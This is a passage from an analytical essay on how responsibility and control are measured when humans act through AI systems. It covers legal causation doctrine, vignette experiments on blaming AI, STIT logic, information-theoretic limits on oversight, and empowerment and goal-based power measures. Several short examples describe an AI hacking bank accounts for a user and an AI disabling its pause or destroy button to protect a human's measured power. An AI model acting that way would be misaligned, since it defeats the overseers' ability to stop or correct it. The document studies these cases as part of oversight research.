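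Many court decisions don't fit the formula. In *Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. Her refusal was carefully considered, but the court held that it did not break the chain of causation. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords held that a drug user's decision to inject himself did break the chain from the man who had supplied the drug. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that philosophers treat an addict craving his next fix as a standard example of someone who is *not* free. When a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots at the suspect but kills the hostage, the officer may be liable for negligence, but his deliberate shot doesn't relieve the suspect of liability.

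In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. After months in a coma, he lived in constant pain, and he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that there was no murder case to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said the jury should consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury then convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

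*Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes that courts must weigh several factors, including whether the first person intended or could foresee the harm. Wright (2001), in *Causation in the law*, describes critics who go much further and would replace the concept of causation with social policy goals, redefine it in terms of those goals, or keep it only as useful rhetoric.

Another weakness of the formula as a test of control is that it treats the second person's freedom as ending the first person's influence. A manager can have a great deal of control over what a free and well-informed employee does if the employee reliably follows her instructions. The employee's freedom reduces the manager's control only if it makes the employee's response less predictable or less dependent on her instructions.

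### When the intermediary is an AI system

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the doctrine down into more specific conditions. To break the chain, the later actor must

- act after the defendant and contribute significantly to the harm;
- act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied;
- be highly culpable, usually because they intended the harm or were reckless about it;
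- act voluntarily, which excludes reflexes and acts under threat, natural necessity or legal duty;
- be a responsible agent, and so not very young, insane or very drunk.

An AI agent that follows an order to commit fraud fails the second condition, because the user supplied the motive. If the agent chooses fraud to carry out a harmless request, the answer depends mainly on whether an AI system can be culpable and can be a responsible agent.

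If it can't, its decisions never break the chain. A user who asks it to commit a crime remains responsible, as she would if she sent a small child to steal, which seems right. But the doctrine also doesn't protect a user whose harmless request leads to a crime she had no reason to expect. A court would have to protect her in another way, for instance by requiring that the harm be foreseeable.

If an AI system can be a responsible agent, its free choice of a criminal method could relieve the user of responsibility for the crime. The more independence she gave the system, the more easily she could avoid responsibility, so people would have a legal incentive to supervise AI systems less.

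If a human follows an AI system's advice to do something harmful, her free and informed act would normally break the chain of causation back to the system and its developer. But it may be hard to decide whether she was informed. In *Field*, a man encouraged his victim, from whom he stood to inherit, to drink large amounts of whisky, intending to kill him. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's decision to drink was informed only if the victim knew of this intention, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this surprising, since the victim knew exactly what he was drinking. If the court was right, someone who follows an AI system's advice without knowing the system's goal may not be making an informed decision either.

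### How people judge humans and AI systems in a chain

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how people without legal training judge these chains. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causal role, blame and ability to foresee the harm. They also rated how likely the harm would have been without each party's contribution.

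In the first experiment, 50 people read the basic story and gave the AI a mean causality rating of 80, compared with 42 for the user. Later experiments varied who chose the goal and the method, and then swapped the roles. More than 50 people read each version.

| Version | Human's causality | AI's causality |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
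| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells the human to hack the bank | 56 for the AI's instruction, 84 for the human's hacking | |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

When the AI instructed the human to hack the bank, participants gave the human a causal rating of 84 and the AI a rating of 56. They rated the human as more causal whether the human ordered the hack or carried it out. When one party asked the other only for money, they gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack.

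The first version shows that people distinguish between parties who are equally pivotal. Participants thought the harm would have been about equally unlikely without the human's instruction and without the AI's hacking, with mean ratings of 24 and 22, yet they rated the human 20 points higher for causality. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little autonomy when it followed an explicit order. In an earlier study by Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, where both parties were human, people generally chose the person who carried out the order as the cause.

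These judgments only partly resemble Hart and Honoré's formula. The AI's independent choice of a criminal method lowered the user's rating, but not close to 0. Even when the AI chose both the goal and the method, the user's rating was 48. In that version, he had only told the system about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and this led it to pursue money and power. He triggered the hack but had no control over it, so the ratings can't be used to measure control.

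The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system despite learning in tests that it could attack banks. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user. In the other, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated this developer about as causal as the AI. Adding the developer barely changed ratings of the AI but lowered ratings of the user, significantly in the second version.

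In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool received a causality rating of 78 and the language model 69. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same. Like Shapley shares, these ratings can depend on how many parties the description includes.

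All five experiments used variations on one story about a bank, and some comparisons are between groups recruited for different experiments. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants how much control they thought each party had.

### Making another agent choose

STIT logic gives a stricter answer to whether one agent can control another's choice. If a human and an AI choose at the same moment, the human can see to it that the AI sees to φ only if φ was settled anyway. The proof uses STIT's assumption of independence of agents:

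1. Suppose the human's choice guarantees that the AI sees to φ, in the Chellas sense.
2. By independence, the AI could still make any of its choices, so each of them must guarantee φ.
3. Every possible history belongs to one of those choices, so φ is true on all of them and is therefore settled.

In symbols, [human stit][AI stit]φ implies □φ. The deliberative operator requires that φ is not settled, so [human stit][AI dstit]φ can never be true.

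Even if the human acts first, she can't guarantee that the AI will deliberatively see to φ at the next moment, as Lorini and Sartor (2014) prove in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*. If she could, φ would be true on every history still open at that moment, so it would be settled and the AI would have no real choice about it. She can therefore guarantee φ only by leaving the AI no alternative.

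Lorini and Sartor solve the problem by marking some of an agent's choices as the ones it prefers. They call these choices "rational", meaning only that they fit the agent's own preferences. Agent *i* then *influences* agent *j* to bring about φ if

*i* sees to it that, at the next moment, if *j* makes a preferred choice, *j* deliberatively sees to φ.

In one example, two people choose in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears, so if the first eats the apple, the second will eat the banana. She could still choose the pear, so the banana is her own choice, but the first person has influenced it. A human can influence an AI agent in the same way by removing its preferred option, and an AI that draws up a shortlist can influence the human reviewer who chooses from it.

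The definition of *strong influence* adds the condition that the second agent's preferred choice would not have led to φ, whatever the first agent did. The fruit example meets this condition because the second person would have eaten the apple if it had still been there. The definition also applies to chains, such as when a human influences an AI agent to influence a subagent.

Influence in this sense requires neither intention nor knowledge. If the manager leaves the account unlocked and the AI prefers to empty it, she has strongly influenced it to do so, even if she didn't know its preferences. The logic therefore doesn't distinguish ordering the AI to act from giving it the opportunity. To control the AI through its preferences, she would also have to know them. That is difficult with a system whose preferences depend on how someone words a request, and a system that doesn't act on stable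 preferences may not fit the definition.

Lorini and Sartor (2015) later extended the approach in *Influence and Responsibility*, using influence to define responsibility for causing another agent to break a rule, which resembles an accomplice's liability. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021) extended it to persuasion and deception in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, where one agent changes another's beliefs rather than the actions available to it.

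### Effects that pass through another agent

Someone investigating a past decision may want to know how much of an action's effect came from other agents' responses to it. Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This might be because E works, or because E is useless and the clinician would have rejected it and chosen a treatment that works.

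Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents, here the clinician. They compare three situations:

- The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they then would.
- The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it actually did.
- The AI recommends C and later acts as it actually did, but the clinician does what she would have done in the first situation.

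The clinician-specific effect is the probability of survival in the third situation minus the probability in the second. If the clinician would have replaced E with a treatment that works, the patient survives in the third situation and the effect is 1. If she would have accepted E and E works, she also accepts the AI's recommendation of C in the third situation, so the patient dies and the effect is 0. In both cases, recommending E would have saved the patient.

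Earlier methods measure *path-specific effects* by blocking some of the arrows in a causal diagram. This can give wrong results when there are several rounds of treatment. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient's condition becomes critical. A different first treatment could change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions, but one natural way of blocking the arrows gives an effect of 0. Restoring the arrow from treatment to condition fixes this, but the method can then give a nonzero effect through a clinician who never overrides the AI.

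Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure in a sepsis simulator, using computer policies for both the AI and the clinician. The AI recommended one of eight treatments in each of up to 20 rounds, and the clinician accepted or replaced each recommendation. The AI's training had overstated the benefits of antibiotics and understated those of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, so the clinician had reason to disagree. A parameter set how much the clinician trusted the AI.

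For each level of trust, they took 100 simulated patients whose treatment had failed and looked for single alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. This gave 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, meaning that most of the benefit would have come through the clinician's response. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted all of the AI's actions, while the path-specific measure stayed positive.

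An auditor could therefore use the measure to look for reviewers who approve whatever an AI recommends. But no real clinicians took part, and the method requires a model of what a reviewer would have done in situations that never occurred. It also assumes that chance affects each variable in a consistent order. Assuming the wrong order could cause large errors in a simpler test, in which six agents moved through a network and the researchers knew the correct values. The sepsis results were more robust across several orders.

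Agent-specific effects aren't shares of control. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave dividing a total effect among the agents and the environment to future work. The measure also gives the same value whether the AI deliberately steered the clinician or couldn't predict her response.

### How much information an intermediary can pass on

Information theory sets a limit on the human's influence when the only path to the outcome runs through an intermediary. In the chain from the manager's instruction H through the AI's action A to the outcome O,

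I(H; O) ≤ I(A; O)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. The human can't share more information with the outcome than the AI does. To see why, split the information that H and A together carry about O in two ways:

I(A; O) + I(H; O | A) = I(H; O) + I(A; O | H)

If the instruction affects the outcome only through the AI's action, and nothing else links them, then knowing the instruction adds no information about the outcome once the action is known. The second term on the left is therefore 0. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(H; O) can't exceed I(A; O). A similar argument shows that it can't exceed I(H; A), the information that the instruction shares with the AI's action.

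The table gives examples in which the human picks one of two instructions with equal probability, and any errors are equally likely whichever one they pick.

| How the chain behaves | AI and outcome (bits) | Human and outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| AI always obeys, and its action always works | 1 | 1 |
| AI obeys 90% of the time, and its action always works | 1 | 0.53 |
| AI obeys 90% of the time, and its action works 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.32 |
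| AI chooses at random, and its action always works | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows that a human can act through an AI without losing any influence. Douer and Meyer's ResQu formula would still give her a share of 0, because the AI's action predicts the outcome perfectly. It would also give her a share of 0 in the last row, where the AI ignores her. The mutual information between her instruction and the outcome distinguishes the two cases.

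A human's influence on the outcome weakens as the chain of agents gets longer. If five agents pass on a yes-or-no instruction and each reverses it 10% of the time, the final action matches the original instruction only about 66% of the time. The mutual information between the human's instruction and the outcome is then just 0.08 bits.

The limit also applies to empowerment. If a human can only approve or reject an AI's plan, she can convey at most 1 bit per decision, however detailed the plan is. She can avoid the limit if she has a second path to the outcome, such as a stop button that doesn't depend on the AI. The AI may also do what she wants by predicting her wishes, but then her instruction contributes nothing.

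An AI that decides which cases a human sees also limits how often she can have influence. If it refers one yes-or-no decision in twenty to her, she can contribute at most 0.05 bits per case on average, however good her judgment. In the X-ray study by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, nearly all the errors were on images the AI had not referred to the simulated doctor, so the doctor had no influence over them.

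## Where these definitions and empowerment disagree

Counterfactual dependence, enforcement and ResQu shares can each give a different result from empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions could carry about what happens next. The table compares the measures in six cases, two of which have a variant. Unless a row lists a different outcome, the outcome is whether software is released or whether the lamp is lit.

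| Case | Is she pivotal? | What can she enforce? | ResQu share | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has the final say and always follows the AI's recommendation | always | a release or a stop | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp, AI's switch set by a coin flip she can't see | always | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp, she sees the AI's switch first | always | on or off | 1 | 1 |
| She is the only reviewer, and the AI proposes half the time | half the time | a stop | 0.62 | 0.32 |
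| She is one of three reviewers, the AI always proposes and the other two are sure to veto | never | a stop | undefined | 0 |
| The same three reviewers, as a group | always | a stop | undefined | 1 |
| She picks one of 1,024 screen colours, and the AI alone decides on the release | never, for the release | her colour | 0 for the release | 10 for the screen, 0 for the release |
| The AI releases software exactly when it correctly predicts that she wants it to | never | nothing | 0 | 0 |

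ResQu shares depend on what people actually do, so these figures assume that the AI recommends a release half the time and that the sole reviewer vetoes half the time. In the lamp example, the human flips a fair coin to set her switch or, if she can see the AI's switch, to decide whether she wants the lamp lit. When a veto is certain, nothing is released, and the share is undefined because the formula would divide by an entropy of 0.

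### Ability and its exercise

The human with the final say has a ResQu share of 0 because she always agrees with the AI, but this habit doesn't affect her empowerment. As *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains, the empowerment calculation holds fixed how results depend on actions and varies only how often the agent takes each action.

Counterfactual dependence agrees with empowerment here, since a different decision would have changed the result every time. Suppose the outcome has two possible values, and the model fixes everything except her choice and its effects. Her empowerment is then 1 bit if her choice is pivotal, because she can produce either result, and 0 if it isn't, because she can produce only one. Her average empowerment over many occasions equals the probability that she is pivotal. The two measures disagree about such an outcome only when the empowerment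 calculation leaves something uncertain that the counterfactual holds fixed.

Douer and Meyer measure what people actually contribute because an operator's *role responsibility*, the duties she has to answer for, can differ from her *causal responsibility*, her influence on the results. If she has the duties but little influence, she may become what other researchers call a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame when the system fails.

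Empowerment detects only one way this can happen. Her empowerment over the result is 0 if her employer holds her responsible for a process but gives her no authority to change it. But if she has the authority and never uses it, her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as that of a reviewer who regularly stops bad releases.

### What she knows about the others

In the lamp example, counterfactual dependence holds the AI's coin flip fixed at its actual result, which the human doesn't know. Her choice carries no information about whether the lamp is lit, so her empowerment is 0. If she sees the AI's switch first, she can determine with certainty whether the lamp is lit, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

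*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* distinguishes *context-free* empowerment, which measures an agent's general ability to affect what it later senses, from *context-dependent* empowerment, which measures that ability in one particular state of the environment. In the hidden coin example, the context-free value is 0 bits, but the context-dependent value is 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. If we use the context-dependent value, we credit the human with full control while she is still guessing, just as we do when we fix the code in the keypad example.

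The sole reviewer's 0.32 bits come from a short calculation. Let q be the probability that she stays silent. If she vetoes, there is no release. If she is silent, the release goes out half the time, so its overall probability is q/2. Her veto leaves no uncertainty about the result and her silence leaves 1 bit, so an average of q bits remains once her choice is known. The mutual information is

I = h(q/2) − q

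where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. To find the maximum, we set the derivative with respect to q to 0:

½ log₂[(1 − q/2) / (q/2)] − 1 = 0

The ratio in square brackets must therefore be 4, which gives q/2 = 1/5 and q = 2/5. At that value,

I = h(1/5) − 2/5 ≈ 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits

which is exactly log₂(5/4). The best way to send information through this channel is to veto three times in five, because a veto has a certain result and silence doesn't.

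If we calculate empowerment separately for each case, she has 1 bit when the AI has proposed a release and 0 when it hasn't. The average is 0.5 bits, which matches the share of cases in which she is pivotal. The figure of 0.322 bits applies before anyone knows whether there will be a proposal.

Expectations about colleagues affect empowerment in the same way. When two colleagues are sure to veto, a third reviewer cannot change the result, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. If each colleague instead vetoes nine times in ten, independently of the other, her silence leads to a release one time in a hundred, and she has about 0.005 bits. In both cases she can enforce a stop, and her degree of responsibility when all three veto is 1/3.

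Adding up the three reviewers' separate empowerment values does not measure how much control they have together. Their values add up to 0, although the three have 1 bit when treated as one agent. The sum can also be too high. If each reviewer can count on the other two to stay silent, each has 1 bit and the sum is 3, but the group still has only 1 bit.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent necessarily increases its empowerment when it learns an accurate causal model of the world. This isn't true of every version of empowerment. If the AI's switch at the lamp is always at 0, the context-dependent value is 1 bit even for a human who doesn't know the switch's position. The claim is plausible if the calculation averages over everything the agent doesn't know. Yiu and colleagues nearly make this point when they note that reinforcement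 learning researchers don't usually treat an agent's internal model as part of its state.

### Which outcomes count

A user who can choose among 1,024 screen colours has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment, ten times as much as a human with the final say over a release. Few people would think the user had more control over the AI. Empowerment depends on how many results an agent can produce and tell apart, regardless of how much those results matter.

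This is sometimes an advantage. Yiu and colleagues compare a rotary dimmer with an ordinary light switch. The dimmer is more empowering because it gives finer control over the light. If its dial set the brightness at random, like a wheel of fortune, it would be less empowering than the switch, even though it would still produce many different brightness levels.

Total empowerment can mislead when someone uses it to judge human control over an AI system. A company could take away a user's say over releases, add a menu of colours and report that her empowerment had risen from 1 bit to 10. One remedy is to name the outcome first and measure only her empowerment over that, which gives 0 bits for the release. Counterfactual measures avoid this problem because they already require a named outcome.

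Naming the outcome doesn't show how much it matters, though. A veto over a typo in a help page and a veto over an attack on a power grid can each give 1 bit of empowerment, and their holders are equally pivotal.

### An AI that predicts her wishes

In the last case, the AI never asks the human anything. It releases software exactly when it predicts that she wants it to, and its predictions are always right. If she wants a release half the time, her wishes share 1 bit of information with the outcome, the most that a yes-or-no outcome allows. But she has no button or veto, and nothing she does affects the outcome, so her empowerment is 0.

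She arguably has control, because she always gets what she wants, and if she had wanted something else, she might have got that instead. By contrast, a reviewer with a veto may still not get what they want if the AI proposes nothing.

The causal model determines whether the release depends on her wishes. If the AI detects what she wants at the moment of decision, perhaps from her expression, changing her wish would change the release. If it predicts her wish from last year's records, her wish and the release agree only because both reflect what she was like last year. If she had changed her mind this morning, the AI would still have gone ahead. Records of the AI's past successes would look the same in both cases.

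Even if the AI tracks her current wishes, she doesn't choose what to want in the way she chooses whether to press a button. She also can't correct the AI's mistakes. If an update makes its predictions wrong in 5% of cases, she has to accept the wrong result each time. An AI that made the same predictions but offered them as advice would be just as convenient and would also give her 1 bit of empowerment. It seems better to say that the first AI serves her without being under her control.

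A third possibility is that the AI predicts from the messages she writes. Those messages are her actions, so she could have obtained a different release by writing different ones. Her empowerment over a longer period is then above 0, but this helps her only if she knows how the AI reads her messages.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham proposed an alternative to empowerment in their 2025 paper, partly because Klyubin and colleagues' measure doesn't mention goals. They start with a set of goals that a human might have, each of which is a set of states she might want the world to be in. Her power is

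W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the possible goals g, and V(g) is the probability that she would reach g if it were her goal. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. With ζ = 2, which they favour, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0.

V(g) comes from a model of how people behave. With some probability, the human follows a habit or social norm. Otherwise she tends to pick the action that looks best to her, but she makes mistakes and may be wrong about what other people will do. She also expects the worst of the AI unless it has publicly committed to acting differently. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption, which they don't claim is realistic, because it gives an AI that tries to increase her power a reason to make commitments.

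This table gives her power with ζ = 2 when the goals are the two possible results or, for the screen, the 1,024 colours.

| Case | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| Final say, and she would overrule the AI if she disagreed | 1 | 1 |
| Final say, but she follows the AI whatever she wants | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp, AI's switch set by a hidden coin flip | 0 | −1 |
| Lamp, AI's switch always at 0, but she doesn't know | 1 | −1 |
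| Lamp, she sees the AI's switch first | 1 | 1 |
| Sole reviewer, AI proposes half the time | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One of three reviewers, others always veto | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly reliable choice of 1,024 colours | 10 | 10 |

The sole reviewer's power equals her empowerment only by coincidence. She can stop a release with probability 1 or obtain one with probability 1/2, so her power is log₂(1 + 1/4). If the AI proposed a release nine times in ten, her power would be 0.86 bits and her empowerment 0.76 bits.

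Negative values mean that chance affects the result more than she does. If k results are equally likely whatever she does, her power with ζ = 2 is −log₂ k. If one result is certain whatever she does, her power is 0. Empowerment is 0 in both cases.

#### The bound on empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure of power is never below empowerment for a single choice if ζ = 1, each result is a separate goal and the human is perfectly rational. Let m(o) be the highest probability of result o under any action, and let M be the sum of m(o) over all results. Her power is then log₂ M. Dividing each m(o) by M gives a probability distribution over results, and no action makes any result more than M times as likely as it is under that distribution. Learning which action she took therefore can't give more than log₂ M bits about the result.

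For the sole reviewer, M is 1 + 1/2, so her power is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits, while her empowerment is 0.322 bits. With a higher ζ, the formula gives an upper bound only on a reduced form of empowerment, which subtracts a penalty for results that stay unpredictable once the action is known. Her power at the lamp with the hidden coin can therefore be −1 even though her empowerment is 0.

The bound also fails for people who aren't fully rational. A human who has the final say but always follows the AI's recommendation has 1 bit of empowerment. Her power is 0, though, because she would reach only the result the AI recommends.

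#### The 2026 version

The 2025 formula rested partly on choices that seemed convenient. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive it from axioms. One is that adding a goal a person can't reach doesn't change her power. Another is that her power rises if the more attainable of two goals becomes more attainable and the other becomes less attainable by the same amount. A third is that power adds up across independent situations. The only formula that satisfies all the axioms is the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1.

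The new version also covers goals that she might reach at any time, and gives less weight to later success. At least one possible goal always counts as already attained, so an individual's value cannot be negative.

This measure of power differs from empowerment in how it treats human mistakes. Suppose an AI will do A or B on command, the human gives or confirms the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the human's ability to reach either goal is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again whenever she doesn't confirm, her ability rises to 0.964. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, so an AI that maximises her power will ask once, whereas an AI that maximised her empowerment would have no reason to ask.

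Too many options can also reduce a user's power. Suppose she picks the colour she wants 55% of the time when there are ten to choose from, and each further colour makes mistakes more likely. In Heitzig and Potham's model, her power is highest with ten colours, at about 1.6 bits. With 1,024 colours, she would pick the right one only about 1% of the time, and her power would be −3.1 bits in the version without an already attained goal.

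#### Which disagreements it removes

Goal-based power best handles disagreements that arise from what the human knows. If the AI's switch at the lamp is always at 0 and the human doesn't know this, she can only guess. If the AI publicly commits to leaving its switch there, her power rises from −1 to 1 bit. Empowerment with the AI's switch at 0 is 1 bit both before and after the announcement.

It also narrows the gap between being able to control an outcome and exercising that control. Suppose two reviewers have the final say, and both have agreed with the AI every time. One would have overruled it if she had wanted a different result, so her power is 1 bit, while the other would have agreed regardless and has 0 bits. Neither empowerment nor the ResQu share distinguishes them, though someone still has to find out what each reviewer would have done.

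The definitions and empowerment still differ in how they treat other people. Empowerment is averaged over the goals other people might have. If three reviewers always veto out of habit, whatever their goals, each has 0 bits. If each colleague would veto only when she wanted a stop, and both goals count equally, the third reviewer has about 0.09 bits, even if both colleagues actually want a stop today. The main version also adds up individual power without giving groups any power of their own. With its usual settings, three reviewers at 0 bits have an aggregate of −log₂ 3, or about −1.6 bits, although together they could allow the release. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead define collective power through goals that a group might pursue.

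Whether the screen colours cause the same problem here depends on the list of goals. If every colour is a goal, the user again gets 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that listing many more variations of some goals than of others can distort the measure and makes it open to manipulation. They suggest making every possible state a goal instead, which removes the need for a list but still counts the colours.

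Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI neither knows nor guesses what the human wants, so it can't act differently for different goals. If it is going to release the software, she can "reach" a release but not a stop, and her power is 0. If the AI instead predicted her wishes correctly and followed them, she would reach either goal with certainty and have 1 bit of power, the same as someone with the final say. The measure would then no longer distinguish being able to decide from having someone else decide well on her behalf.

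Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns her goals and weights each goal by its probability. This would weaken her protection. If the AI removes her ability to stop a release, her loss is 1 bit under the original formula. Under the weighted formula, the same removal is a loss of only 0.014 bits if the AI is 99% sure that she wants the release.

A person's power over the world can also conflict with her control over the AI. In one of their examples, the human has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves its pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven at each opportunity, and it usually disables a button that would destroy it. This behaviour protects her power by this measure, but it would fail Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience, which requires the AI to shut down whenever she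 requests it.

### What makes people feel in control

In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) tested whether any of these measures matches how people think about control. They define the sense of control as being ready to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet, and show that each existing measure captures only one of three things: how many distinct actions are available, how many results are certainly reachable, or how many are possibly reachable. Their own measure, *degree-ℓ empowerment*, starts with the highest probability of reaching each result in one step. The number ℓ works similarly to Heitzig and Potham's ζ. Values above 1 emphasise certainty, values below 1 emphasise possibility, and a value of 1 is equivalent to counting distinct actions.

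In the experiment, 71 people played a game about collecting gold in virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid. A coin would appear at random in one of the outer squares. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable the results were. In each of 132 rounds, participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in, knowing that the experimenter would then pick the best action for them.

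Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 participants, predicting more than 80% of their decisions. A simple count of actions was best for 17, and a model with a separate value for every room was best for the other four. About two thirds of the 50 preferred rooms where more squares were possibly reachable, and about one third preferred those where more were certainly reachable. People who described themselves as being in charge of their own lives tended to have lower values of ℓ, though the researchers say this needs more data.

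The preference for possibility conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which require ζ to be above 1. For example, suppose one room has two squares that are certain to be reachable, and another has five that are each reachable with probability 0.3. With ζ = 2, their formula gives sums of 2 and 0.45, so the first room is better. With ζ = 1/2, it gives 2 and about 2.7, so the second room is better. Their axiom may still be a sound rule for designing AI systems, since people can prefer long shots in a game and still want a stop button that always works. But it doesn't describe what most of these participants preferred.

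Yiu and colleagues found a different pattern with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines resize stars. One machine made every star the same size, whichever slot it went into. Another made a large, medium or small star depending on the slot. The third made all three sizes at random.

| | One size | Size follows the slot | Random size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
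| Goal-based power, ζ = 2 (bits) | 0 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Adults who would keep it for work | 18% | 75% | 7% |
| Children who would keep it for work | 31% | 49% | 20% |

Both measures correctly predict the favourite machine, but only goal-based power also predicts that people would choose the one-size machine over the random one. The paper gives 66.7% for adults who chose the random machine, which must be an error for 6.7%, since 75% chose another machine. When asked which machine to keep for play, 59% of adults still chose the one whose results followed the slots, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly.

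The two experiments are hard to reconcile if people have a single, fixed idea of control. A preference for possibility would favour the random machine over the one-size machine, but the adults in Yiu and colleagues' experiment chose the one-size machine for work. The tasks may explain the difference, because coins in the gold game could appear anywhere, so being able to reach more squares gave more chances to win. Neither experiment asked participants how much in control they felt. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* reports that a measure combining available actions, certainty and possibility also predicted people's preferences when preparing to avoid punishments.

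Studies of infants give more direct evidence that control is rewarding in itself. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot. Three-month-olds learned to make the mobile move, and in a later study babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, even though only kicking moved it. Varying an action and watching what changes is also how one would discover a channel between actions and results. In another experiment, babies smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred whatever they did.

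People may also care who set up a machine that acts on its own. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Having a third party program or operate the robot reduced their sense of agency more than having the robot act autonomously. One explanation is that someone who programs a robot has already influenced what it will do. A measure that covers only what happens after the robot begins to act would miss that influence. The sample was small and all the participants were under 35, so the result is suggestive at best.

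### Whether empowerment is the better measure of human control

The case for empowerment is strongest where counterfactual measures give people credit for luck, as they do with guesses at the lamp and the keypad. Empowerment is 0 in both cases when averaged over what the person doesn't know, which fits the ordinary view that neither person has control. A designer can also calculate empowerment before anything has happened, and so see that replacing a reviewer's final say with a veto over occasional proposals lowers the reviewer's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.322 bits.

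Empowerment is also easier to measure. It depends only on how likely each result is under each action, which an experimenter can estimate by assigning actions at random. The experimenter can't always determine from the same data how often someone was pivotal, as the example of the lamp with the hidden coin shows.

But a single number of bits doesn't show which results a person can bring about. The sole reviewer, who can always stop a release but can obtain one only half the time, has 0.322 bits. So does someone who can always obtain a release but can stop one only half the time. For a dangerous system, the difference between them is what matters most. Interventional probabilities show this difference, since the probability of a stop is 1 if the reviewer vetoes the release and 1/2 if the other person objects to it.

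Small values can mislead in the same way. If the AI proposes a release once in a hundred cases, the sole reviewer's empowerment is about 0.005 bits, the same as that of a reviewer whose two colleagues each veto nine times in ten. Yet the sole reviewer has complete control over whether anything dangerous goes out, while the second reviewer is nearly redundant. A defender of empowerment can correctly reply that it should be measured after the AI makes a proposal, which gives the sole reviewer 1 bit, but this amounts to asking whether she would then be pivotal.

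Counterfactual measures are also the only useful ones after an accident. Suppose a faulty release went out because a reviewer stayed silent. Her empowerment would have been the same if she had vetoed it, so empowerment can't show what she contributed. An investigator has to know what would have happened if she had acted differently, and then what she could have known at the time.

For a single outcome named in advance, such as whether an AI system stops, empowerment adds little to the interventional probabilities it is calculated from, and it doesn't indicate whether a person's actions make the outcome more or less likely. It is more useful when nobody can list the important outcomes beforehand, for example when checking whether an AI system that manages someone's affairs is gradually leaving her with fewer options. A fall from 10 bits to 3 would be worth investigating, even though it wouldn't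 show whether she had lost the choice of a colour or the ability to dismiss the system.
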